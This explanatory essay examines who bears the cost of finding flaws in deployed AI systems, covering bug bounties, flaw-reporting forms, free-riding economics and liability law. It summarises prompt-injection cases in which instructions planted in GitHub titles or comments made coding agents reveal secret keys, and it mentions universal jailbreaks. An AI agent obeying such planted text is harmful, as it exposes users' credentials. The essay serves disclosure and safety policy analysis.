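# Who should bear the cost of discovering failures in deployed AI systems

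## What does it cost to find a failure in a deployed AI system, and who pays now?

People keep finding failures in AI systems after companies have tested and released them. To find one, someone has to spend working hours searching, buy access to the system, and write a report that someone else then has to check. The finder may also risk a lawsuit. Companies, universities, charities, governments and ordinary users all bear parts of this cost, and often they aren't the ones who benefit. How they divide it affects safety, because a dangerous failure that nobody can afford to look for stays in the system until it does harm.

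In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan reported such a failure to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The failure was in an AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. The agent reviewed proposed changes to software on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and discuss code. It read titles and comments that outsiders could write, and it could not reliably tell material to review from instructions to obey. A stranger could plant an instruction in a title or comment, a technique called prompt injection, and get the agent to reveal secret keys. With help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan got the same approach to work on agents from Google and GitHub.

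Confirmation took months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked whether the technique could also reach GitHub access tokens. It could, and Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid Guan in November. GitHub at first called it a known issue that it "could not reproduce", then paid in March 2026. Guan published the findings in April. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the payments as $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. Together they would buy about 39 hours of work at $50 an hour. None of the three companies issued a public advisory, so a business running an older version might never learn of the danger.

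### Terms and roles

A flaw is a condition or behavior of an AI system that lets it violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has yet occurred. An incident is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Both definitions follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form. What Guan found was a flaw, and it would have led to an incident if a thief had used it to steal a company's keys.

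A developer is an organization that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it, as Anthropic and Google do. A deployer uses a model, often someone else's, in its own product or operations, such as a software firm that uses Claude to review its code. An outside researcher tests a system without being an employee or contractor of its developer. An evaluator is an organization whose business or mission is testing AI systems, funded by a developer, a fund, a donor or a government.

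Some flaws are transferable, meaning that a flaw found in one developer's system also exists in other developers' systems. Guan's was one example. In August 2026 another team presented related flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reported that deployers could inherit these flaws because the vendors shipped similar default settings. A month later, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported a flaw shared by products of four companies.

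Discussions of who should bear the cost tend to confuse four roles: paying for a search, carrying it out, controlling its scope and publication, and being harmed if nobody finds the failure. Guan and the two helpers chose the targets and carried out the search, and they or whoever paid their wages paid for it upfront. Guan decided when to publish the method, while the vendors decided whether to warn their customers, who stood to lose their keys.

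The roles are different when a contractor does the testing. In late July 2026, the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular knew the common cause weeks before the public had the full list of companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the general point that when an assessment relies on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication.

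Even a government can help test AI systems while having little control over the testing. For a joint test of AI agents in 2025, researchers at Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running any of the models. The paper treats control over a test's design as separate from control over the computing, data, money and model access the test needs, and an evaluator may have one without the other.

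### The parts of the discovery cost

Discovery cost means everything spent until a flaw is known and confirmed. Its parts are searching, model access, legal risk, reporting and triage.

Searching for failures mostly takes skilled people's time, and the amount varies enormously. The security researchers in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* said they needed "less than 72 hours". Such figures come from searches that succeeded, since nobody reports the ones that failed. If only one search in five finds anything, the cost of a finding includes the four failed searches.

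Model access can be very cheap. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a safety test for AI that supports caregivers, running four models through 17 scenarios cost $2 to $5. Longer tasks cost more. *LongSearchEval* (2026), which measures how well models search the web over many steps, budgeted about $1,812 for collecting the models' outputs and another $1,131 for processing and judging them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that benchmarking costs had stayed level or risen even as the price of any given level of performance fell steeply, and that one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, cost thousands of dollars to run on some models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) gave a middle estimate of $221,000 and a high estimate of $368,000 for the model use in about 230,000 evaluations in a shared repository. All these tests have a fixed list of questions, but a search for an unknown flaw has no set end, so its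 budget can only be a guess.

Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Careful researchers weigh these risks before starting, so they are a burden even if neither happens.

Reporting a flaw takes longer than it sounds. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymity. Anthropic gives no reward for a report too thin to reproduce the problem from, so finders must document the problem at their own expense. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' systems has to notify each company separately. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes writing directly to 368 application makers (deployers, in the sense used here) about one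 kind of flaw. At fifteen minutes a message, that would take 92 hours.

Whoever receives a report must triage it, which means checking it, judging its severity, removing duplicates and sending it to people who can act on it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the finder reached it and the location. Most forms ask only for the model name or leave the rest to free text, so someone must later reconstruct what the form omits.

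Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to break its rules across a wide range of requests. It works on models from four developers, and finding and documenting it costs the researcher $10,000.

| Entry (all numbers invented) | Outside researcher | Each of four developers | Users and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
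| Searching: 120 hours at $50, dead ends included | −$6,000 | | |
| Model access | −$1,200 | | |
| Legal risk: a 1% chance of an $80,000 bill | −$800 | | |
| Documentation and four reports: 40 hours at $50 | −$2,000 | | |
| Triage | | −$1,000 | |
| Expected loss avoided | | +$6,000 | +$100,000 |
| Balance | −$10,000 | +$5,000 | +$100,000 |

The discovery cost is $14,000 and the avoided losses are $124,000, so the search is worth almost nine times what it costs. The researcher still loses $10,000. A bounty, a payment to an outsider for a valid report, would transfer money to the researcher without changing the total. The entry for legal risk also makes the researcher's position look better than it is. An average of $800 means that 99 researchers in 100 pay nothing and one pays $80,000, and a person without an employer's lawyers may reasonably refuse that risk.

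### Why testing before release does not remove the need

New uses make it difficult for a developer to bear the whole cost before deployment by testing until no failures remain. Longpre and colleagues hold that developers and deployers cannot identify all critical flaws, particularly when people use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) estimated that about a billion people used these systems, in at least tens of languages, and doubted that company test teams included a fluent speaker of each.

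Tools also change after release. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems, and many companies built software on it. Two years later the small firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in such software, including products of Amazon Web Services. Fixes were available for the five flaws it had made public, but many it had reported privately were still unfixed, according to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. Tests of a model in 2023 could not have covered these connections because they did not yet exist.

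Developers keep changing the models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to state the conditions under which they remain valid. Repairs also need testing. Anthropic responded to Guan's report by removing one tool from the agent, but Guan told SecurityWeek that the method would still work in principle with a different text.

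Rare failures are expensive to find before deployment. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it occurs once in ten million conversations, a developer who runs 100,000 tests has a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce about ten cases daily. The developer would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of finding it before deployment. At the 3 to 10 cents per conversation in *InvisibleBench*, those tests would cost between $0.9 million and $3 million for one version of one model. Testers who attack a system deliberately do far better than random sampling when they know what they are looking for, but they have less of an advantage when nobody has imagined the failure.

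Early testing is still worth its cost, especially for failures that would be catastrophic the first time they happened. Some of the search for other failures has to happen while the system is in use.

### Who pays in 2026

Developers pay their own staff, who have the deepest access to the systems and know them best, to look for failures. Outsiders can duplicate this work and bear the cost themselves. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described an attack that made Claude reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid the finders no bounty, saying it had already identified it internally. The finders had no way of knowing this beforehand.

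Developers also hire evaluators, usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Under this auditee-pays model, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator, which makes the evaluator dependent on the company. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would reduce this dependence.

Philanthropic grants and free credits for model use support much of the work outside companies. Adan and colleagues treat grant money as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but credits from a developer or cloud provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Credits make the search for failures less expensive, but if they come from the company under test, that company can end the search. Among the 12 African evaluation projects Adan and colleagues studied, no team that designed its own tests without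 controlling the resources behind them reached more than partial independence.

Taxpayers pay for testing through state institutes. Ten members of an international network of these institutes, including the European Union's AI Office, have taken part in three published joint tests. They divided the work according to their resources, and the institutes that led each test also ran the models.

Companies sometimes pay to find failures in their rivals' AI systems. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a paper by two Microsoft researchers, showed that an eavesdropper on a network could often guess the topic of an encrypted conversation with an AI system from the size and timing of the data packets. The researchers tested 28 models, including ones from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Alibaba, with up to 21,716 queries to each, and then worked with providers on initial countermeasures. Microsoft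 had a reason to look because its own products were among those affected, but its competitors received the same findings without running the queries.

Academics and independent researchers rely on small budgets or work in their free time. *The Price of Progress* says the expense of testing strains small groups more with each model they include, and gives the example of a single long-context test of GPT-4 that cost the test's makers $5,000. Bounties repay some of this expense when a researcher finds a flaw. Microsoft paid 562 researchers more than $20 million in its latest bounty year, though for software bugs generally, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*.

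Users and deployers lose time, money or privacy when they run into a failure that no one had looked for. Much of what they learn is then wasted. Longpre observed in 2025 that people who find a flaw tend to email a single company, post it on social media, or keep it to themselves because they do not know where to send it. Deployers may not know they are at risk. Many of those who answered the warning about leaking prompts were surprised that outsiders could extract their hidden instructions, and the maker of a popular travel-planning application had left a working access key in its instructions.

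### Externality and public good

Economists call an effect on people outside a decision an externality. A developer that releases a flawed system saves the cost of further testing, but part of the resulting harm falls on people who never agreed to that tradeoff, which makes it a harmful externality. Searching for failures also has a beneficial externality. In the invented ledger, users and the public gain $100,000 from a search they neither ordered nor paid for, and a researcher who weighs only their own costs and rewards has no reason to count that gain.

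The knowledge that a search produces is also close to a public good. One person's use of a public good, such as street lighting, leaves no less for others, and nobody can practically shut others out. Knowledge of a flaw always has the first property, since four developers can use the same report to repair their own models. It has the second only once it is published. Until then, a finder can sell it, a contract can require an evaluator to keep it confidential, and a vendor can fix its own product without telling anyone while a rival's customers remain in danger.

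Knowledge of a failure also helps people who mean harm. A published jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a developer until the repair is in place, so developers have a legitimate reason to delay releasing the technical details. They have much less reason to withhold a warning that older versions are unsafe. As the knowledge spreads among those who can make repairs, it prevents more harm, but the searcher finds it harder to charge for it. A developer can then free ride by waiting for someone else to search and using the result.

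## Why is there too little searching when everyone benefits from it?

The invented jailbreak in the ledger above costs $10,000 to find and report. Knowing about it saves each of the four developers $6,000 in expected losses, or $5,000 after $1,000 of triage. A developer that paid for the whole search would lose $5,000, so none would pay for it alone, even though the search would save the four of them $20,000 in total. If they split the bill, each would pay $2,500 and come out $2,500 ahead.

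Splitting the bill is hard to arrange because each developer does better if the others pay. Suppose three of the four put in $3,333 each and still come out about $1,667 ahead. The fourth pays nothing and, if it gets the report anyway, gains the full $5,000, so each developer would rather be the fourth. If a second developer drops out, the remaining two only break even and have no reason to continue.

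None of these sums includes the finding's $100,000 value to the public. One developer would pay at most $5,000 for the search, and four cooperating developers at most $20,000, but the finding is worth $120,000 to everyone together. Even if they cooperated fully, the developers would turn down a search that cost $60,000, half of what the finding is worth.

### Three ways in which safety depends on effort

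In 2004 the economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out who does the work when several parties depend on a system that can fail. Each party *i* chooses an effort *x*<sub>i</sub>, pays *c*<sub>i</sub> for every unit of it, and gains *v*<sub>i</sub> if the system works. The probability *P* that it works rises with *F*, a measure of everyone's effort taken together, so the party's expected gain is

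*P*(*F*) × *v*<sub>i</sub> − *c*<sub>i</sub> × *x*<sub>i</sub>.

Varian compared three versions of *F*: the sum of all efforts, the highest single effort and the lowest.

When *F* is the sum of everyone's effort, a case Varian called total effort, each party keeps working until one more unit would cost it more than it gains. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the most effort. Once it has supplied that amount, nobody else gains by adding more, so it does all the work and the others free ride. The total is always less than would be best for the group, because the party doing the work counts only its own gain. Another party might also be able to do the same work at lower cost.

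The jailbreak example shows how large the shortfall can get. Suppose each additional $1,000 spent on searching has a 22% chance of finding the jailbreak if earlier spending missed it. The probability of finding it after spending *x* thousand dollars is then *P* = 1 − e<sup>−*x*/4</sup>. The table gives the amount beyond which more searching costs more than its expected gain, depending on whose gains count.

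| Whose gains count | Value of the finding, after triage | Spending that pays | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $5,000 | $900 | 20% |
| All four developers | $20,000 | $6,400 | 80% |
| Developers, users and the public | $120,000 | $13,600 | 97% |

Adding developers would not raise the $900. Varian showed that when identical parties each act alone, their total effort stays at what a single party would supply, while the best amount for the group grows as parties are added.

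The total effort case applies to flaws spread too widely for any one tester to find them all, such as failures in particular languages or occupations. Someone who tests a model's farming advice in Kiswahili adds to the coverage provided by someone who tests legal advice in Polish.

When *F* is the highest single effort, or best shot, Varian again finds that one party works and the rest wait. Transferable flaws come closest to this case. Once one team has found a universal jailbreak that works on four developers' models, a second team adds nothing by finding it again. It makes sense for the team with the lowest costs to search, provided that the others help to pay and receive the result. Varian also considered parties that act in turn. The first can commit to doing nothing and leave the work to the second, and the system is then no more reliable than if both had acted at once, and may be less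 so. A developer with a small, fixed testing budget could push the search onto a rival with more to lose in this way.

When *F* is the lowest effort, or weakest link, nobody can free ride, because no one else's work makes up for the party that does least. Nobody gains by doing more than that party either. Safety ends up at the level preferred by the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost.

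When attackers can choose between models, the model that is easiest to break is the weakest link. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the figure at $58 for the easiest model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two hardest and estimated that an attacker would need more than $14,000. An attacker refused by a well-defended model can switch to a poorly defended one, so more searching on the strong models adds little to the public's safety.

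The weak models lack repairs. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defenses already exist. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies (2025) likewise attributed safety gains to engineering investment. More capable models were not reliably harder to break.

The gap between $58 and $14,000 does not fit Varian's weakest-link result, under which the careful developers would have cut their effort to the level of the careless ones. The careful developers evidently gain something from their own safety that doesn't depend on how safe the others are.

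### How far a developer's own interest goes

If that private gain is large enough, the developer will pay for the search. A company that stands to lose $50,000 from the jailbreak will pay $10,000 to find it, regardless of who else benefits.

Anthropic suffered a large loss of this kind in June 2026. The US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak in Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They returned on July 1, more than two weeks later. A developer that could face such a suspension has reason to spend far more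 than $10,000 to find jailbreaks before others do.

Anthropic then opened a channel through which anyone may report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. Its program for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is more closed, since researchers must be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, infer that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. The inference rests on one company, but it fits the idea that developers search hardest for failures whose consequences they expect to bear.

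According to the law firm Steptoe, however, Anthropic said that the capability in question was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, one developer bore the whole penalty for a problem that several shared.

Developers have the most reason to search for a flaw when it hurts them or their paying customers, and when they can trace the harm to its source. For example, in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they were sharing methods for detecting Chinese attempts to train rival models on their models' outputs. They share these methods through an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Each company loses sales if a competitor copies its model, so they had reason to look for copying without outside persuasion.

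Concern for reputation puts little pressure on developers when the victims aren't their customers. The targets of a fraud or an attack may never learn which model helped prepare it, and they can't punish its developer by taking their business elsewhere. Developers can even benefit from staying silent, because one that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing loses something by acknowledging a universal jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent one to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

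### Findings that do not travel

Finding a flaw protects only the people who hear about it. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* also describes finders who tell one developer or nobody. It summarizes a 2025 position paper whose 34 authors include security specialists, lawyers and AI researchers. It gives no count of such cases, so the evidence is the testimony of experienced people. If the finder of the invented jailbreak tells only one developer, the other three lose $5,000 each. The public may also lose most of its $100,000, because an attacker can use one of the three unrepaired models.

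The FLARE-AI study by Longpre and colleagues offers firmer evidence. It compared 12 reporting systems. AI developers run four of them (one at Anthropic, one at Google and two at OpenAI), and all four accept reports only about the developer's own systems. Three have a stated process for sharing reports with others, but the study found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models plausibly have the same flaw. Some sharing happens in confidence, so outsiders would not see it.

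Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations in the summer of 2025. Many researchers who look for flaws did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Researchers who want to warn several companies must fill in a different form for each, and most forms don't allow anonymity. Some stay silent for fear of legal trouble, which a safe harbor would reduce.

Contracts can also stop a finding from reaching other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality agreements in their bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether someone who has signed one may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Finders could share a method with another developer who could fix the flaw and still keep it from attackers. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks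 explicitly allows finders to tell other vendors.

### One report, many recipients

Longpre and Appel propose a standard report for anyone who finds a flaw. It would include the system's name, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, and the policy that the system violated. For a flaw in a model's outputs, the finder would also state how often the bad output appears. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, a developer who tries it once and gets a harmless reply might otherwise dismiss the report.

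FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a working version of this idea. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a finder can fill in as many as 30.

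The finder can then download the report or send it to any developers, security agencies and public databases they choose. When the report names a model, the software suggests recipients and converts the report into the formats they use. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

In the invented ledger, documentation and four separate reports took 40 hours. If the first report took 16 hours and each of the others took 8, a single submission would save 24 hours, or $1,200, and reduce the researcher's loss from $10,000 to $8,800. The search would be more valuable because all four developers would learn of the flaw, but each would have less reason to pay for its own search because it would get the report for free. Better routing therefore needs to be paired with a way to pay searchers, such as a pooled fund. Better routing also gives recipients more reports to check. It is still unknown whether FLARE-AI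 increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future studies.

Timing is harder to settle with a form. If one developer repairs its model within a week and the finder then publishes the method, attackers can use it on the other three. Longpre and Appel want a Disclosure Coordination Center to manage this. The center would receive a report, work out which data suppliers, developers, hosting services and application makers need it, and notify them and the relevant government agencies. For a sensitive flaw, it would set a period of secrecy, consider requests to extend it, and then inform the public.

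The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988, accepts reports of software security flaws, coordinates repairs among vendors and publishes advisories, and no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. FLARE-AI can already send reports there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an AI counterpart that would also grade each report, pay the finder from money that developers contribute, and publish how long repairs take for each model. Those repair times would be especially useful where safety depends on the weakest developer, because governments and customers could use them to identify that developer.

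The comparison with software has limits. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that there may be no patch to issue when an AI agent uses access it should not have had (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). A center then could not use a finished repair to decide when to end the secrecy.

It would also need a common scale for prioritizing reports. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that it had worked on with partner companies. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).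 Flaws that transfer between models are hard to score on a scale that compares a jailbreak with existing tools. If a jailbreak works on four models, each developer might argue that its own model gives attackers little, because they could use one of the other three.

### What developers share with each other now

The Frontier Model Forum also runs the most developed exchange between competitors. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Under the agreement, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, for example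 to test their own models or strengthen their safeguards.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security vulnerabilities by February 2026, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked it to publish how much its members use the exchange.

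If all four developers in the invented example belonged to the forum, one member's discovery could reach the others without any work by the finder. But the agreement does not require anyone to search, and it does not cover SpaceXAI, the Chinese developers or most businesses that deploy models. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Membership does not guarantee repairs either, since one of the two models that FAR.AI broke for less than $300 came from a member.

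An alliance of more than 120 organizations around the chipmaker Nvidia is planning a wider exchange. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, proposed in August 2026, would take confidential reports of security incidents and near misses. Krell expects the near misses to be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes cases in which an agent tested a boundary and failed to cross it.

### Reasons against sharing widely

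Each additional recipient makes an unrepaired jailbreak more likely to leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the overall chance is about 4% with four recipients and about 40% with fifty. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of flaws would attract attackers. This risk is a good reason to limit who receives the working method, but not to tell only one developer, because someone else may find the same jailbreak and use it on the other three models.

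A detailed report can also reveal company secrets, such as how a developer's safeguards work or what its unreleased models can do. Sharing may lose the developer a commercial advantage too. If it has paid $10,000 for the finding, passing it on gives its three rivals benefits worth a combined $15,000, and the developer gives up a chance to be safer than they are.

Reciprocity can make up for this. Suppose each of the four developers finds one such flaw a year and shares it. Each spends $10,000 on searching, gains $20,000 from the four findings, and ends the year $10,000 ahead. But a developer that receives the other three findings without searching ends the year $15,000 ahead. The exchange will last only if members can see who contributes, which is a practical reason to publish figures on its use.

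Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and companies have reason to be nervous about it. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats (Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Companies have also asked for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

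Unlike a slowdown, a warning about a jailbreak does not limit what customers can buy. The forum's members have exchanged such warnings under rules they designed to comply with antitrust law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over exemptions suggests. The law gives developers good reason not to share prices, release dates and product plans, but much less reason to withhold a jailbreak from the companies whose models it works on.

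## Does liability make developers look for failures or avoid knowing of them?

In the invented ledger, users and the public stand to lose $100,000 from the jailbreak, and no developer counts this loss when it decides how hard to search. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, can make developers count it. Suppose courts charged each of the four developers a quarter of it. Finding the jailbreak would then be worth $30,000 to each developer after triage, up from $5,000. If a given amount of spending still gave the same chance of finding the jailbreak, a developer acting alone would spend about $8,100 on searching instead of $900, and its chance of success would rise from 20% to 87%.

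Courts rarely make a company pay so automatically. A victim has to prove the harm and its cause, and often the company's fault as well. The best evidence may be the company's own test results, so a developer may prefer to have none. The strength of this incentive depends largely on how courts treat a developer that did not look for failures.

### Negligence, strict liability and the cheapest avoider

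Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* explains a test from Judge Learned Hand that American courts often use. A defendant is at fault if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Following common practice isn't a complete defense. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They argue that, by the same reasoning, voluntary AI safety standards already carry some legal weight.

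Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), American courts typically apply this rule to manufacturing defects, such as a mouse in a bottle of soda, and apply negligence mainly to design defects, which are present in every unit. A flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, so it looks more like a design defect.

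Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic study of accident law, proposed that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts apply this idea by asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. The court doesn't have to work out the right precaution, because the party that bears the loss has reason to do so.

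It is less obvious who should be liable when the hard part is discovering the flaw. Suppose a hospital uses a model to write discharge letters, and the model sometimes misstates the dose of one drug. A nurse who checks the letters may notice within a week, while the developer may not know that anyone uses its model this way. But the hospital cannot retrain the model, and if hospitals bore the loss, each one would have to repeat the search. A developer that bore the loss could pay hospitals to report what they notice, then repair the model for all of them. The developer should therefore usually bear the loss from a flaw in the model itself, even when someone else could find the flaw at lower cost. A deployer is the better party to charge for a flaw it introduced, for example by giving an agent access to keys the agent didn't need.

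In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the economist Steven Shavell considers a company that can pay to find out how dangerous its activity is before choosing its precautions. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes as well as its precautions, so it investigates exactly as much as is worthwhile. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court considers only the company's precautions or also its decision not to investigate.

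### Having to publish can make testing less attractive

Testing also affects sales. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, asked what happens when a company must publish whatever it learns. In their model, a company doesn't know how much harm its product will do but can pay for a test to find out. Customers know the range of possible harms and their probabilities, but they don't know the result for this product or whether the company ran a test.

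One of their numerical examples, rescaled here to dollars and 100 possible customers, shows how the model works. An AI tool is worth $70 to ten customers and $50 to the other 90, and supplying it costs nothing. The expected harm to each user has a 25% chance of being $40 and a 75% chance of being $60, for an average of $55. A test costs $200 for half the companies that make such tools and $1,000 for the others. At first, no company is liable for harm.

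Suppose the law requires companies to publish all results. A company that doesn't test can sell only to the ten keenest customers, who will pay $70 − $55 = $15 each, for a profit of $150. If a test shows low harm, the company can charge $10 and sell to all 100 customers, earning $1,000. If the test shows high harm, only the ten keenest will buy, at $10 each, and the company earns $100. Before subtracting the cost of the test, the expected profit with testing is 0.25 × $1,000 + 0.75 × $100 = $325. Testing therefore raises expected profit by $175 but costs at least $200, so no company tests.

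Now suppose companies may keep quiet about bad results. Customers become suspicious of silent companies, but they can't tell which ones found high harm and which never tested. If the companies that can buy a test for $200 do so, then of every 1,000 companies, 500 haven't tested, 375 are hiding a bad result and 125 are advertising a good one. The average harm among the silent companies is $57.14, so each of a silent company's ten customers pays $12.86. A test is now worth $217.86, so the companies that can get one for $200 buy it.

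| Rule | Profit without a test | Expected profit with a test, before its cost | Value of the test to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, all results published | $150.00 | $325.00 | $175.00 |
| No liability, silence allowed | $128.57 | $346.43 | $217.86 |
| Strict liability, with or without publication | $150.00 | $325.00 | $175.00 |

Companies gain more from testing when they are allowed to stay silent about the results, because they can hide a bad result and because customers' suspicion hurts companies that don't test. Customers who buy from a company hiding a bad result pay $12.86 for a tool that is worth only $10 to them after accounting for the harm. Society still gains slightly in this example, by an average of $12.50 per company, because some companies discover and advertise that their tools are safer than expected.

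Polinsky and Shavell also give an example in which compulsory publication is better than allowing silence. The chance of low harm is 80%, and companies with the cheaper test use it under either rule. Allowing silence therefore produces no extra testing and only misleads customers. On the same scale, society gains $790 per company with compulsory publication and $700 without it.

The same reasoning applies under negligence. If courts set the standard of care correctly, companies meet it and never pay damages, so customers still bear the harm and care about test results. Polinsky and Shavell considered only negligence in making the product. The result would change if courts also treated a failure to test as negligent.

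Under strict liability, customers expect compensation, so they no longer care about the test result. A company that finds low harm charges all 100 customers $50 and pays each $40 in compensation, while one that finds high harm charges the ten keenest $70 and pays each $60. Its profits are the same as under compulsory publication, so the test is worth $175 to the company whether or not it must publish. Strict liability removes the reason to hide bad news from customers, but it may not make testing profitable. In this example the test costs $200, so no company buys it, even though it is worth $225 to society. The $50 difference between the test's value to society and its value to the company is the expected gain to the keenest customers, who would pay $70 but are charged only $50 when harm turns out to be low.

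### Which assumptions fail for AI

Polinsky and Shavell assume a company chooses its precautions before it learns the test result, so testing can change prices and purchases but cannot lead to a repair. AI developers often can repair a flaw once they know about it. Suppose the company could respond to a bad result by spending $5 per user to reduce the harm from $60 to $40. The test would then be worth $475 under every rule in the table. The conflict between publishing and testing is therefore most serious for flaws without a cheap repair, such as AI agents' susceptibility to prompt injection.

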